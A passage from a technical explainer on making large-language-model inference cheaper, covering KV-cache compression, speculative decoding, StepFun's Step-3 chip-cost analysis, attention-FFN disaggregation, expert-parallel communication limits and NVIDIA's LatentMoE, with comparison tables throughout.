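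Singh concludes from published results that quality does not drop at 8 bits and barely drops at 4, and that 2 bits work only with methods like KIVI. KIVI's developers reported scores close to those of the uncompressed model on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. But when Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) tested a strengthened version of KIVI on Llama-3.1-8B in *XQUANT*, the average score fell from 48.5 to 39.9. They were promoting a competing method, so the test is not neutral, but it suggests that the early results do not carry over to every model.

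DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores its main cache in FP4, with an FP8 scale for every 16 numbers. The chip converts the numbers back before calculating, so the format reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, as it did for V4's experts, and reports only a marginal loss. It kept the recent-token windows in FP8 because they were more sensitive.

### Recomputing the cache

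XQuant, proposed by Tomar and colleagues, applies recomputation to decoding. It stores each layer's input X instead of the keys and values, which the chip recalculates from X for every new token. In a model with multi-head attention, the keys and values together are twice as large as X, so this halves the cache. Rounding X also reduces accuracy less than rounding the keys and values. On Llama-2-7B, 4-bit XQuant uses 13% of the original memory and raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.54. KIVI at 2 bits uses 14% and raises it to 6.42.

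A variant stores the difference between each layer's input and the next layer's. These differences are small because each layer only adds an adjustment to the vector it receives, so they can be rounded even more coarsely with little loss of accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, the variant cuts memory use by a factor of 10 and raises perplexity by 0.01.

XQuant's advantage shrinks in most current models, which use GQA or something more compact. In Llama-3.1-8B, X is twice as large as the keys and values combined, so XQuant instead stores two shorter projections of X, which take exactly as much space as the keys and values would. Its remaining advantage is better accuracy at the same number of bits. The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the LongBench average and one of its tasks, 2WikiMQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

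| Bits | Cache size | Average, KIVI | Average, XQuant | 2WikiMQA, KIVI | 2WikiMQA, XQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no compression) | 100% | 48.5 | 48.5 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 27% | 48.4 | 48.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| 3 | 20% | 47.2 | 47.9 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 14% | 39.9 | 44.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |

XQuant also adds arithmetic, because it recalculates the keys and values of the entire text in every layer for each new token. Tomar and colleagues calculate how long a text can get before this recalculation takes longer than reading memory, for an H100 variant with 756 TFLOP/s of compute and 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. With 2-bit storage, the limit is 2,300 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 40,600 for Llama-3.1-8B.

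These limits are for a single user. In a batch, they apply to the combined length of all users' texts, because the chip has to do the arithmetic while it reads the weights, and it reads them only once per batch. With 32 users, Llama-3.1-8B would reach its limit at about 1,300 tokens each. On current chips, XQuant is therefore mainly a way to fit a longer text into memory. Tomar and colleagues present it as a bet on future hardware, because they expect arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than bandwidth.

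### Writing more than one token per pass

Speculative decoding leaves the cache unchanged but uses each read of it for several tokens. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first mismatch. Because the tokens belong to the same text, they share the same cache, so checking them together raises the arithmetic intensity of attention. Adding more users cannot do this for long texts.

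DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in draft component called a multi-token prediction (MTP) module. The module is one extra layer, trained together with the rest of the model, that predicts one token beyond the next. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80–90% of these predictions. Each pass then yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average, which fits the reported 1.8-fold increase in generation speed.

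The method does not change answer quality, because the main model checks every token. It slightly reduces total throughput, because the chip does extra arithmetic for the draft layer and for guesses that the main model rejects. This matters little when the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle during memory reads, but more when a server is busy enough for arithmetic to be the limit.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adjusts for this with a draft component, DSpark, which proposes five tokens at once and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each one. The server then sets how many to check for each user based on its current load.

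### Does the model still find what it needs?

Loss of recall from cache compression can be hard to notice. Singh objects that studies often report average scores, which can hide a sudden failure on particular tasks. The problem is clearest with eviction, which deletes tokens from the cache. Methods that keep only a quarter of the tokens retain 96–99% of the original score on broad long-text benchmarks, but they do much worse on tests that ask for one specific detail, because the model cannot retrieve a detail from a deleted passage. Singh advises against any eviction where exact retrieval is critical.

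The LongBench results above show a milder form of the same problem. At 3 bits, XQuant lowers the average score by 0.6 points but the 2WikiMQA score by 3.2. Scores on a single task are noisy, but KIVI shows the same pattern, lowering the average by 1.3 points and the 2WikiMQA score by 4.1.

In V4's selection step, as in DSA, an entry skipped for one token remains available for the next. Merging is more like eviction, because once a layer merges 128 tokens into one vector, it loses any details the vector does not capture. The model can recover those details only through the CSA layers, and only if the indexer picks the right entries.

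The published long-context scores for V4 come from DeepSeek itself. In one of the tests, OpenAI's MRCR, the model must retrieve a particular item from among several similar ones hidden in a long conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* shows V4-Pro scoring above 0.82 with eight such items at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, but only 0.59 at 1 million. The headline MRCR score of 83.5 out of 100, presumably an average over text lengths, does not show this drop.

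Other models also struggle at this length, so the decline is not necessarily due to compression. In DeepSeek's tests at up to 1 million tokens, V4-Pro did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than Claude Opus 4.6:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 83.5 | 76.3 | 92.9 |
| CorpusQA | 62.0 | 53.8 | 71.7 |

DeepSeek considers CorpusQA, which asks questions about large collections of documents, closer to real use.

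V4 also outscored its predecessor on LongBench-V2, a harder successor to LongBench. The base version of V4-Flash scored 44.7, compared with 40.2 for the base version of V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. This makes a large general loss from compression unlikely. But DeepSeek also changed the training data, including more long documents, and better data could have masked some harm from the new attention. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on the same data with and without merging, then comparing recall at 1 million tokens.

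## Step-3: a model designed around four chips

MLA reads less memory but requires more arithmetic, and some chips have no spare compute for it. StepFun designed Step-3, released in July 2025, with this problem in mind. The model has 321 billion parameters, 5 billion of them for processing images, and uses 38 billion per token. DeepSeek-V3 has twice as many parameters but uses slightly fewer per token. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* argues that neither the total number of parameters nor the number used per token predicts the cost of decoding. StepFun instead compared how well each model suits four chips: the H800, H20, A800 and Ascend 910B.

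### Matching attention to the chip

For long texts, the arithmetic intensity of attention is about 2q/(k × w) at any batch size, where q is the number of query heads, k is the number of key-value heads and w is the number of bytes per number. In Step-3, 64 query heads share a single key and value, which gives 128 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache. In Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model with grouped-query attention, 16 query heads share each key and value, which gives 32. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 512 because all 128 heads use the same cached vector as both key and value.

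A chip runs attention most efficiently when this number is close to its own ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth.

| Chip or model | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B attention | 32 |
| H20 | 74 |
| Step-3 attention | 128 |
| A800 | 156 |
| Ascend 910B | 175 |
| DeepSeek-V3 attention | 512 |
| H800 | 591 |

The H800 and H20 ratios are twice those given earlier for BF16, because both chips calculate twice as fast in FP8. StepFun assumes that the A800 and 910B, which lack FP8, store numbers in 8 bits and calculate in 16 bits.

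Step-3's attention design, multi-matrix factorization attention (MFA), reads 11% less cache than V3's MLA and does less than a quarter of the arithmetic. StepFun says MFA is as expressive as MLA, but bases the claim on a theoretical measure of attention's capacity, not on a comparison of trained models.

StepFun deliberately kept attention's arithmetic intensity a little below the compute-to-bandwidth ratios of the A800 and 910B, which leaves room for techniques that raise it. Storing the cache in 4 bits while calculating in 8 would double the operations per byte, as would checking two tokens per pass with multi-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3's intensity is already close to the H800's ratio, so it would gain little from either technique in large batches.

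*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) applies the same rule to every layer of a model, but also describes an advantage of MLA that intensity matching doesn't account for. MLA's small cache lets a chip serve more users at once, which helps provide the large batches that mixture-of-experts layers need.

### What a million tokens cost

To compare costs, StepFun divided each chip's hourly price by its peak arithmetic and by its memory bandwidth, which gives a price per operation and a price per byte. The cost of attention for one token is then

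max(operations × price per operation, cache bytes × price per byte) + projection operations × price per operation

where the projections are the matrix multiplications before and after attention. For the feed-forward part, StepFun counts only arithmetic, assuming batches large enough to keep the chips busy. It assumed hourly prices of $2.00 for the H800, $0.80 for the H20, $0.75 for the A800 and $0.67 for the 910B. The last price is an estimate, because StepFun found no public one.

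The table gives the calculated cost in dollars per million output tokens, for texts of 8,000 tokens.

| Model and part | H800 | H20 | A800 | 910B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, attention | 0.054 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-235B, attention | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| Step-3, attention | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek-V3, feed-forward | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
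| Qwen3-235B, feed-forward | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Step-3, feed-forward | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.035 |

The cheapest chip for attention depends on the model. V3's attention is cheapest on the H800 and costs more than twice as much on the other three chips, while Qwen3's is cheapest on the H20. Step-3's costs about the same on all four. The feed-forward part is always cheapest on the H800, where arithmetic is cheapest.

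When each part of a model runs on the chip that is cheapest for it, a million tokens cost $0.055 for Step-3, $0.062 for Qwen3-235B and $0.068 for V3. At 32,000 tokens of context, the costs rise to $0.129, $0.193 and $0.211. Qwen3-32B, a dense model with only 32 billion parameters, is the most expensive of the four at both context lengths. By the same method, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE would cost more than Step-3 on Huawei's 910B chip, although Pangu uses less than half as many parameters per token.

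Most of Step-3's calculated advantage over V3 comes from its ability to use cheaper chips. If both models ran entirely on H800s, Step-3 would cost only 7% less at 8,000 tokens. On H20s, it would cost half as much. The advantage therefore matters most to a company that has H20s, A800s or 910Bs, and its size depends on the assumed prices.

StepFun also timed single attention layers, and the results partly support the calculation. V3's layer took 3.4 times as long on an H20 as on an H800, while Step-3's took 1.6 times as long. But Qwen3's layer took 2.1 times as long on the H20, although by the calculation it should have run slightly faster there. At StepFun's prices, that makes Qwen3's attention only 15% cheaper on the H20 than on the H800, rather than the 60% in the table.

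The H20's fast memory is most useful when a server has few users. In a test described in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), one server of H20s with enlarged memory produced 271 tokens a second for a single user. The published figure for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, is 383.7 tokens a second.

### Separate chips for attention and experts

StepFun runs attention and the feed-forward networks (FFNs) on separate machines so that each can use the chip that suits it. This is called attention-FFN disaggregation. The attention machines hold the KV caches, attention weights and routers, while the expert machines hold the experts. In each layer, the attention machines send every token's vector to the expert machines in FP8 and receive the result in BF16. If users send longer texts, the operator can add attention machines without changing the expert machines.

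An earlier system, MegaScale-Infer, also separated the two parts, but it took 150 milliseconds per token. StepFun aimed for 50, which gives each user 20 tokens a second. To reach this without leaving machines idle, StepFun divides the users into three micro-batches. While the attention machines process one, the network carries another and the expert machines process the third. Each stage gets a third of the 50 milliseconds, which is about 16.6 ms for all 61 layers, or 272 microseconds per layer.

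If one stage takes longer than the others, the others have to wait, so StepFun adjusts the number of machines on each side until the stages take the same time. It also wrote a communication library, StepMesh, that runs on the servers' CPUs so that communication doesn't take GPU time away from the model.

The time limit also rules out very weak chips. Nvidia's L4 reads 300 GB/s from memory, so it would need about 220 of the 272 microseconds just to read the projection weights for one layer of attention. StepFun recommends nothing weaker than the L20, which has almost three times the bandwidth.

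### How sparse the experts can be

The time limit on communication also restricts how sparse a model can be. A sparser model needs a larger batch to keep its experts busy, and a larger batch takes longer to send. StepFun derives the limit on sparsity as follows.

With 8-bit weights, a batch of B tokens gives an arithmetic intensity of 2B. For a dense model to keep a chip busy, this has to match the chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth:

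B_dense = FLOPs / (2 × Bandwidth)

On an H800 this is about 295 tokens. A mixture of experts needs a batch 1/S times as large:

B_MoE = B_dense / S = FLOPs / (2 × S × Bandwidth)

A token's vector has H numbers, which take one byte each on the way to the experts and two on the way back. For a model with L layers, sending the whole batch has to fit into the time for one layer:

3 × H × B_MoE / Net ≤ 16.6 ms / L

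Substituting B_MoE and solving for S gives

S ≥ H × FLOPs × L / (Net × Bandwidth × 11.1 ms)

where 11.1 ms is two thirds of 16.6 ms. FLOPs and Bandwidth are figures for one chip, and only their ratio matters. Net is the combined speed of a server's eight network links, because each token crosses the network only once per server, as in DeepSeek's training. For an H800 server, Net is 8 × 50 = 400 GB/s.

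Step-3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. For the H800, the bound is

S ≥ 7,168 × 591 × 61 / (400 billion × 0.0111) = 0.058

The H20 has the same network speed but a ratio of only 74, so its bound is 0.007. StepFun assumes half the network speed for the A800 and 910B, which gives bounds of 0.031 and 0.034.

V3 uses eight of 256 routed experts plus the shared one, so S is 9/257, or about 0.035. That satisfies the bound for every chip except the H800, which DeepSeek used. On an H800 cluster arranged like StepFun's, the network could deliver only about 60% of the tokens V3's experts need. StepFun calculates that V3 would have to use 14 routed experts per token to meet the bound on the H800, and suggests that DeepSeek could have done so at little extra decoding cost and perhaps produced a better model.

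Step-3 uses three of 48 routed experts plus a shared one, which makes S about 0.08. StepFun left a margin above the H800's lower bound of 0.058 because that bound assumes network cards deliver 50 GB/s. In practice they deliver closer to 40 GB/s, which raises the bound to 0.073.

### The measured result

StepFun compared Step-3 with figures that DeepSeek had published for V3. In every case, each user received at least 20 tokens a second.

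| Model | Chips | Attention format | Average text length (tokens) | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, live service | 144 | BF16 | 4,989 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek-V3, published profile | 128 | BF16 | 4,096 | 2,324 |
| Step-3 | 40 | BF16 | 4,096 | 3,321 |
| Step-3 | 32 | FP8 | 4,096 | 4,039 |
| Step-3 | 48 | FP8 | 8,192 | 2,643 |

StepFun reports that Step-3 decodes 4,039 tokens per second per GPU, 74% more than DeepSeek-V3's 2,324. The Step-3 figure comes from its best minute, and its long-term average was 3,910. StepFun did not use multi-token prediction.

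The comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. StepFun ran Step-3 on what it calls the latest Hopper GPUs, whereas DeepSeek's figures are for H800s. StepFun also used FP8 for attention, and Step-3's lead falls to 43% with BF16, which DeepSeek used. Step-3 is also half the size of V3. StepFun estimates that a version with more than 600 billion parameters and BF16 attention would reach about 2,880 tokens a second, 24% more than V3. That is probably the best estimate of what the design contributes, though StepFun calculated it without building the larger model.

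The chips running the experts also fell well short of the full utilisation that the cost calculation assumes. In the fastest run, 16 of the 32 chips ran the feed-forward part. StepFun counts 53 billion operations per token for this part, so each of those chips did about 430 trillion operations a second, or 22% of an H800's FP8 peak.

### DeepSeek's alternative: wide expert parallelism

StepFun's bound applies when a few servers hold all the experts. DeepSeek instead spreads them over many servers and runs attention on the same chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* describes a decoding unit of 18 servers with 144 H800s, where each chip holds two routed experts and the shared expert.

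This makes the bound easier to meet because a chip receives only tokens that use at least one of its two routed experts, so S is at least 0.5 locally. DeepSeek sends tokens straight to the destination chip, so Net is that chip's 50 GB/s link, and the bound rises eightfold to 0.47. V3 can therefore barely keep its experts busy on H800s, despite its low overall S.

DeepSeek hides the communication by running two micro-batches at once, as in training. Zhao and colleagues estimate the fastest possible decoding with one expert on each chip. If every chip sends 32 tokens to nine experts each, the exchange takes

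3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

With two micro-batches and 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 ms per token, or 67 tokens a second for each user. Over the NVLink of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives 0.82 ms per token. Both figures are theoretical limits that assume computation takes no longer than communication, but with long texts, attention usually takes longer.

StepFun objects that such a large unit is more prone to network congestion and uneven load, since a few popular experts can delay all the chips. DeepSeek keeps extra copies of busy experts to reduce the imbalance. V3's four-node routing limit also eases the bound, but it may make the model worse.

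Other groups have since made wide expert parallelism work. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that 96 H100s, given 2,000-token prompts, produced 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, or about 2,800 per chip. vLLM, an open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200.

Engineers at the Chinese company Baidu have questioned whether separation suits ordinary clusters. *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest possible utilisation of separated experts on the H800 at 33.1%, compared with about 60% for wide expert parallelism. This limit depends on expert width, which does not appear in StepFun's formula. For each byte sent, an expert does two operations per unit of width, so V3's experts, which are 2,048 wide,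 do 4,096. At the 160 GB/s that NVLink carries in practice, this is enough work to reach 33.1% of the H800's FP8 peak. Step-3's experts are 5,120 wide, so the same calculation allows 83%. Liu and colleagues therefore consider Step-3 better suited to separation than V3, but they note that most developers are moving towards narrower experts and sparser models.

They also dispute StepFun's claim that separation reduces the harm from uneven load. An operator can adjust the batch size in small steps in a wide expert-parallel system, but has to add or remove whole servers in a separated one. In *AFORE*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a simple version of separation can make the problem worse, because an overloaded expert slows the entire expert stage. StepFun partly avoids this by splitting experts across the chips of a server, which is easier with wide experts like Step-3's.

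### When separation pays

Separation also leaves fewer chips to serve users, because chips that hold experts cannot hold KV caches. In one example in *AFD-Ledger* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), separation on 72 H200s raised the experts' utilisation from 27.9% to 84.3%, but total throughput was 29% lower than with the best conventional arrangement. In the paper's calculations, separation did better than conventional arrangements in only 7 of 36 cases where all the chips were the same. Mixing two kinds of chip, as StepFun proposes, gave 0.48 to 1.82 times the conventional throughput for the same pair, depending on the budget and the required speed.

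Those results come mainly from a model that Qiu and colleagues checked against three real deployments. In *FastAFD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a separated system for a GB200 rack and measured it against wide expert parallelism, using the best number of chips for each. By StepFun's formula, the rack's fast NVLink lowers the bound on S to about 0.003, so the network is no longer an obstacle to sparse models.

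The table shows the throughput per GPU of the separated system divided by that of wide expert parallelism, at three text lengths.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.99 |

Against a narrower baseline, with the experts spread over only four GPUs, the advantage would have been 1.30 to 2.36. This helps to explain why earlier studies found larger gains. Fu and colleagues break the ratio down as

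speedup = (batch ratio) × (step-time ratio) × r / (r + 1)

The batch ratio is above 1 if the attention GPUs can serve more users once the experts move to other GPUs. The step-time ratio is above 1 if running experts in parallel with attention shortens each step. The last factor accounts for the added expert GPUs, with r attention servers for each expert server. For Qwen3-235B at 16,000 tokens, the first two factors multiply to 1.28. With 11 attention servers per expert server, the last factor is 0.92, so the product of all three is 1.17.

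Separating attention from the experts therefore works best for a model with heavy experts and long texts, because attention then takes long enough for many experts to finish their work in the meantime. MiniMax-M2.5 has light experts, so separation saves it little time. Qwen3.5-397B gains mostly from larger batches. Most of its layers use a form of attention whose time per token does not grow with the length of the text, so one expert server can support only five attention servers even at 16,000 tokens.

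Speculative decoding makes separation slightly more favourable for models with light experts. Checking four tokens per pass quadruples the experts' work but reads the cache only once, and raised the ratio for MiniMax-M2.5 to as much as 1.08. Fu and colleagues calculate that moving the experts to Groq accelerators, which keep weights in fast on-chip memory, could raise the best ratio to 2.48. That is an ideal limit that excludes the cost of the extra accelerators.

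### StepFun's next model

With its next model, StepFun shifted its priority to fast answers for AI agents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters that uses only 11 billion per token. It replaces MFA with grouped-query attention, and three quarters of its layers attend to only the most recent 512 tokens. StepFun chose grouped-query attention partly because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity while it reads the cache, and can use that capacity to check tokens drafted by three multi-token prediction modules.

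The model also has 288 narrow experts in each MoE layer, and each token uses eight of them plus a shared expert. S is about 0.031, lower than V3's. Because the model has 45 layers and a width of 4,096, StepFun's formula gives a bound of only 0.025 for the H800 at 50 ms per token, which the design would meet. But the bound rises as the time per pass falls. StepFun reports serving the model at about 170 tokens a second on Hopper GPUs. Even if every pass yielded the maximum of four tokens, each pass would take only 24 ms, and the bound would be about 0.05, above the model's S.

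## How many experts, and how wide: LatentMoE, DeepSeek-V4 and memory-sized models

StepFun's formula leaves out expert width, which also affects how easily a chip can hide the exchange of tokens. In 2026 DeepSeek and NVIDIA each worked out how expert width relates to link speed. DeepSeek concluded that a chip can hide all the communication in its new model, while NVIDIA estimated that communication takes nine times as long as computation in a comparable model.

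### How wide an expert has to be

Suppose one token goes to one expert. The token's vector has h numbers, and the expert is d wide. The expert's three matrices have h × d weights each, which makes 6hd operations at two per weight. With FP8 for dispatch and BF16 for combine, the round trip takes 3h bytes. *DeepSeek-V4* divides one by the other:

operations per byte = 6hd / 3h = 2d

A chip can hide the exchange completely if its peak arithmetic divided by its link bandwidth is at most 2d, where d is the width of each expert. V4-Pro's experts are 3,072 wide, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. The model width, h, and the number of experts per token cancel because increasing either one raises arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion.

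The table applies the rule to several chips, using their peak FP8 arithmetic and the one-way speed of each link.

| Chip and link | Operations per byte sent | Smallest expert width |
|---|---|---|
| H800 over InfiniBand | 39,600 | 19,800 |
| H800 over NVLink | 9,900 | 4,900 |
| H20 over InfiniBand | 5,900 | 3,000 |
| GB200 over NVLink | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| H100 over NVLink | 4,400 | 2,200 |

V4-Pro's experts are wide enough for the last three rows, while DeepSeek-V3's, at 2,048, are too narrow for any of the five. The rule is approximate. Somewhat narrower experts may be enough, because chips rarely reach their peak arithmetic rate and the shared expert adds work that can hide some communication. With small batches, loading the experts' weights from memory also slows their computation, which leaves more time for the exchange.

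DeepSeek found that V4's MoE layers spend less time on communication than on computation, but it does not say which links it used. Based on the table, this seems impossible for experts that compute at full speed and communicate over an H800 cluster's InfiniBand, unless the system sends far fewer copies of each token.

Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek widened the experts by half and reduced the number used per token from eight to six. The routed experts now do about 12% more arithmetic per token in each layer but generate a quarter less traffic.

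### Waves of experts

An MoE layer has four stages: dispatch, a first multiplication with two of the expert's matrices, a second multiplication with the third matrix, and combine. An earlier system, Comet, overlaps dispatch with the first multiplication and combine with the second. However, the second multiplication contains only a third of the arithmetic, while combine sends two thirds of the bytes. Since the second multiplication performs 2hd operations and combine sends 2h bytes, Comet can fully hide combine only if the hardware performs at most d operations in the time it takes to send one byte, which is half of DeepSeek's limit.

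DeepSeek-V4's kernel removes this restriction by processing experts in turn in small groups, called waves. It can send one wave's results during the next wave's first multiplication, so only the totals have to balance.

For example, suppose a layer's arithmetic takes 1 millisecond and its communication takes 0.8. They take 1.8 milliseconds if run one after the other. Comet's pairing takes at least 1.2 milliseconds, because combine takes longer than the second multiplication. Waves bring the time close to 1 millisecond, but the first wave's dispatch and the last wave's combine have nothing to overlap with, which adds 0.1 milliseconds when there are eight waves.

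Overlapping communication with arithmetic can at most double the speed, and only when the two take equally long. DeepSeek's measured speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times on Nvidia and Huawei chips are therefore large. For work that needs quick responses, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning, the speed-up reached 1.96 times. Some of that speed-up may come from combining the stages in one kernel, which also removes the delays between separate kernels.

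DeepSeek released the Nvidia version of the kernel as MegaMoE, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists it among the kernels that serve DeepSeek's next model. But the method uses the chip's arithmetic, memory and network heavily at the same time, so the power limit often forces the chip to slow down.

DeepSeek argues that once a link is fast enough to meet the 2d rule, chip makers get diminishing returns from devoting more of the chip's area to bandwidth. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* recommends nearly the opposite, calling fast links indispensable because compressed attention and sparse experts have moved the bottleneck to the network. Which advice fits depends on how wide developers make their experts and how many bits they use for calculations.

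### NVIDIA's estimate of nine to one

Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, took Qwen3-235B as their example. The model has 128 experts per layer, each 1,536 wide, and uses eight per token. They assumed 64 GB200 GPUs in one rack, calculating in FP4 at 10,000 TFLOP/s each and sending 900 GB/s each way over NVLink. A token's vector takes half a byte per number on the way to an expert and two bytes on the way back. In DeepSeek's notation, their calculation is

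communication time / computation time = (2.5h / 900 billion) / (2hd / 10,000 trillion) = 9.0

for d = 1,536. But 2hd is the arithmetic of a single matrix, whereas the experts that Elango and colleagues define later in the same paper have three. Qwen3's size confirms that its experts have three as well. With three matrices each, 128 experts in each of the model's 94 layers hold 227 billion of its 235 billion parameters. With one matrix each, they would hold only 76 billion. Correcting the count reduces the ratio from nine to three.

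The rest of the disagreement with DeepSeek comes from the number format and the width of the experts:

| Assumptions, all for a GB200 | Communication time / computation time |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's estimate for Qwen3-235B | 9.0 |
| With all three matrices | 3.0 |
| With FP8 instead of FP4 | 1.8 |
| With experts 3,072 wide, as in V4-Pro | 0.9 |

Once these differences are removed, the two companies agree. Even in the corrected estimate, communication limits Qwen3 on the fastest Nvidia links in the comparison. FP4 makes the problem worse. It doubles the arithmetic speed relative to FP8 but reduces traffic only from 3 bytes per number to 2.5, because the results still return in BF16.

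Elango and colleagues also calculate when memory speed limits the experts. They find that on a GB200, an expert needs about 1,418 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, while services that must respond quickly typically have a few hundred per expert. Their calculation counts one byte for every number, but an FP4 number takes half a byte, which lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens. Reading weights would still often be the bottleneck for these services, but by a much smaller margin.

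### Sending smaller vectors

NVIDIA wanted a design that would send less data and read fewer weights without making the model worse. The main bottleneck in small batches is reading expert weights, which is proportional to h × d. In large batches, the main bottleneck is the token exchange, which is proportional to h × K, where K is the number of experts per token. Reducing d or K would also reduce K × d, the total width of the experts a token uses. Elango and colleagues expect that to harm quality, based on a theorem about how the error of a simple network falls as it gets wider, so h is the remaining quantity to reduce.

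LatentMoE therefore compresses each token before sending it. For a token vector x, it computes

z = W_down × x

output = W_up × (sum over chosen experts i of p_i × E_i(z)) + shared experts(x)

where z has ℓ numbers instead of h, E_i is an expert and p_i is its weight. The experts work entirely with the shorter vectors. The router and the shared experts still use the full vector x, since they cause little of the traffic.

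With ℓ = h/4, each expert has a quarter as many weights, so the same memory holds four times as many experts. NVIDIA tested two variants, both with four times as many experts. The efficient variant uses the same number of experts per token as before, so the traffic and the weights read per expert fall by a factor of four. The accurate variant uses about four times as many per token, which brings traffic and arithmetic back to roughly their original levels. NVIDIA recommends the accurate variant, which allows far more combinations of experts. There are about 5 billion ways to choose 6 experts from 128, and about 10^38 ways to choose 22 from 512.

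Neither variant changes the 2d rule, because the length of the vector cancels whether it is h or ℓ, so communication is as hard to hide behind the routed experts' computation as before. The efficient variant shortens both the communication and the computation, which helps if the chip can also overlap the exchange with attention or the shared experts. The accurate variant leaves communication time about the same but is meant to produce a better model.

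NVIDIA first tested compression on a model with 16 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active (used for each token), and reported only loss curves. The efficient variant matched the standard model's loss at up to fourfold compression when the number of experts also increased, but its loss was clearly worse without the extra experts. The accurate variant had a noticeably lower loss than the standard model.

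The next tests used a transformer with about 95 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, and a hybrid with 73 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. In the hybrid, most layers that mix information between tokens are Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing KV cache. The table shows benchmark scores in percent.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Code | Mathematics | Common sense |
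|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95B, standard | 8.5 | 29.3 | 59.0 | 40.3 | 64.4 | 74.3 |
| 95B, accurate variant | 8.4 | 34.9 | 62.2 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 |
| 95B, efficient variant | 5.6 | 34.8 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 |
| 73B hybrid, standard | 8.1 | 48.3 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| 73B hybrid, accurate variant | 8.0 | 52.9 | 72.1 | 55.1 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| 73B hybrid, efficient variant | 5.9 | 51.3 | 71.3 | 53.1 | 77.0 | 80.8 |

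The accurate variant did better on every test at both sizes, although NVIDIA had tuned the training settings for the standard model. The large gains on MMLU-Pro deserve some caution because, at 95 billion parameters, the efficient variant also gained 5.5 points there, even though its loss only matched the standard model's. Gains on the other tests were mostly between half a point and three points.

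The evidence on speed is weaker. On two H100s, the 73-billion-parameter model using the accurate variant was 12% slower than the standard model when serving one user. With 4 to 128 simultaneous users, it ranged from 4% faster to 6% slower. Results from two GPUs in one server are also a poor guide to communication among 64 GPUs.

Elango and colleagues used a simulator for larger systems. They estimated that Kimi K2 with LatentMoE would be as accurate as a standard version with 350 billion more parameters, and that the standard version would run 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. They derived the 350 billion figure from the MMLU scores of six much smaller dense models. They trained neither trillion-parameter model, so the direct comparisons at 73 and 95 billion parameters are better evidence.

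### LatentMoE in released models

NVIDIA used the accurate variant in Nemotron 3. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a model that compresses vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and uses 22 of 512 experts per token. Multiplying the original six experts per token by the compression ratio of four would have given 24. Using two fewer saves 11 million active parameters per layer, more than the 8 million that the two projection matrices add. Nemotron 3 Ultra is twice as wide, with the same number of experts and compression ratio.

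*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as other models that use the idea. It notes that NVIDIA chose fourfold compression by experiment, without a general rule for setting ℓ and d together. According to *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), K3 only halves its vectors, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and uses 16 of 896 experts.

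The table compares the designs. Traffic is for one token in one layer, with FP8 on the way out and BF16 on the way back. The last column gives the experts' operations per byte.

| Model | Numbers per vector sent | Experts used | Expert width | Traffic (KB) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 8 of 256 | 2,048 | 172 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4,096 | 8 of 128 | 1,536 | 98 | 3,072 |
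| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 6 of 384 | 3,072 | 129 | 6,144 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 6 of 384 | 2,304 | 92 | 4,608 |
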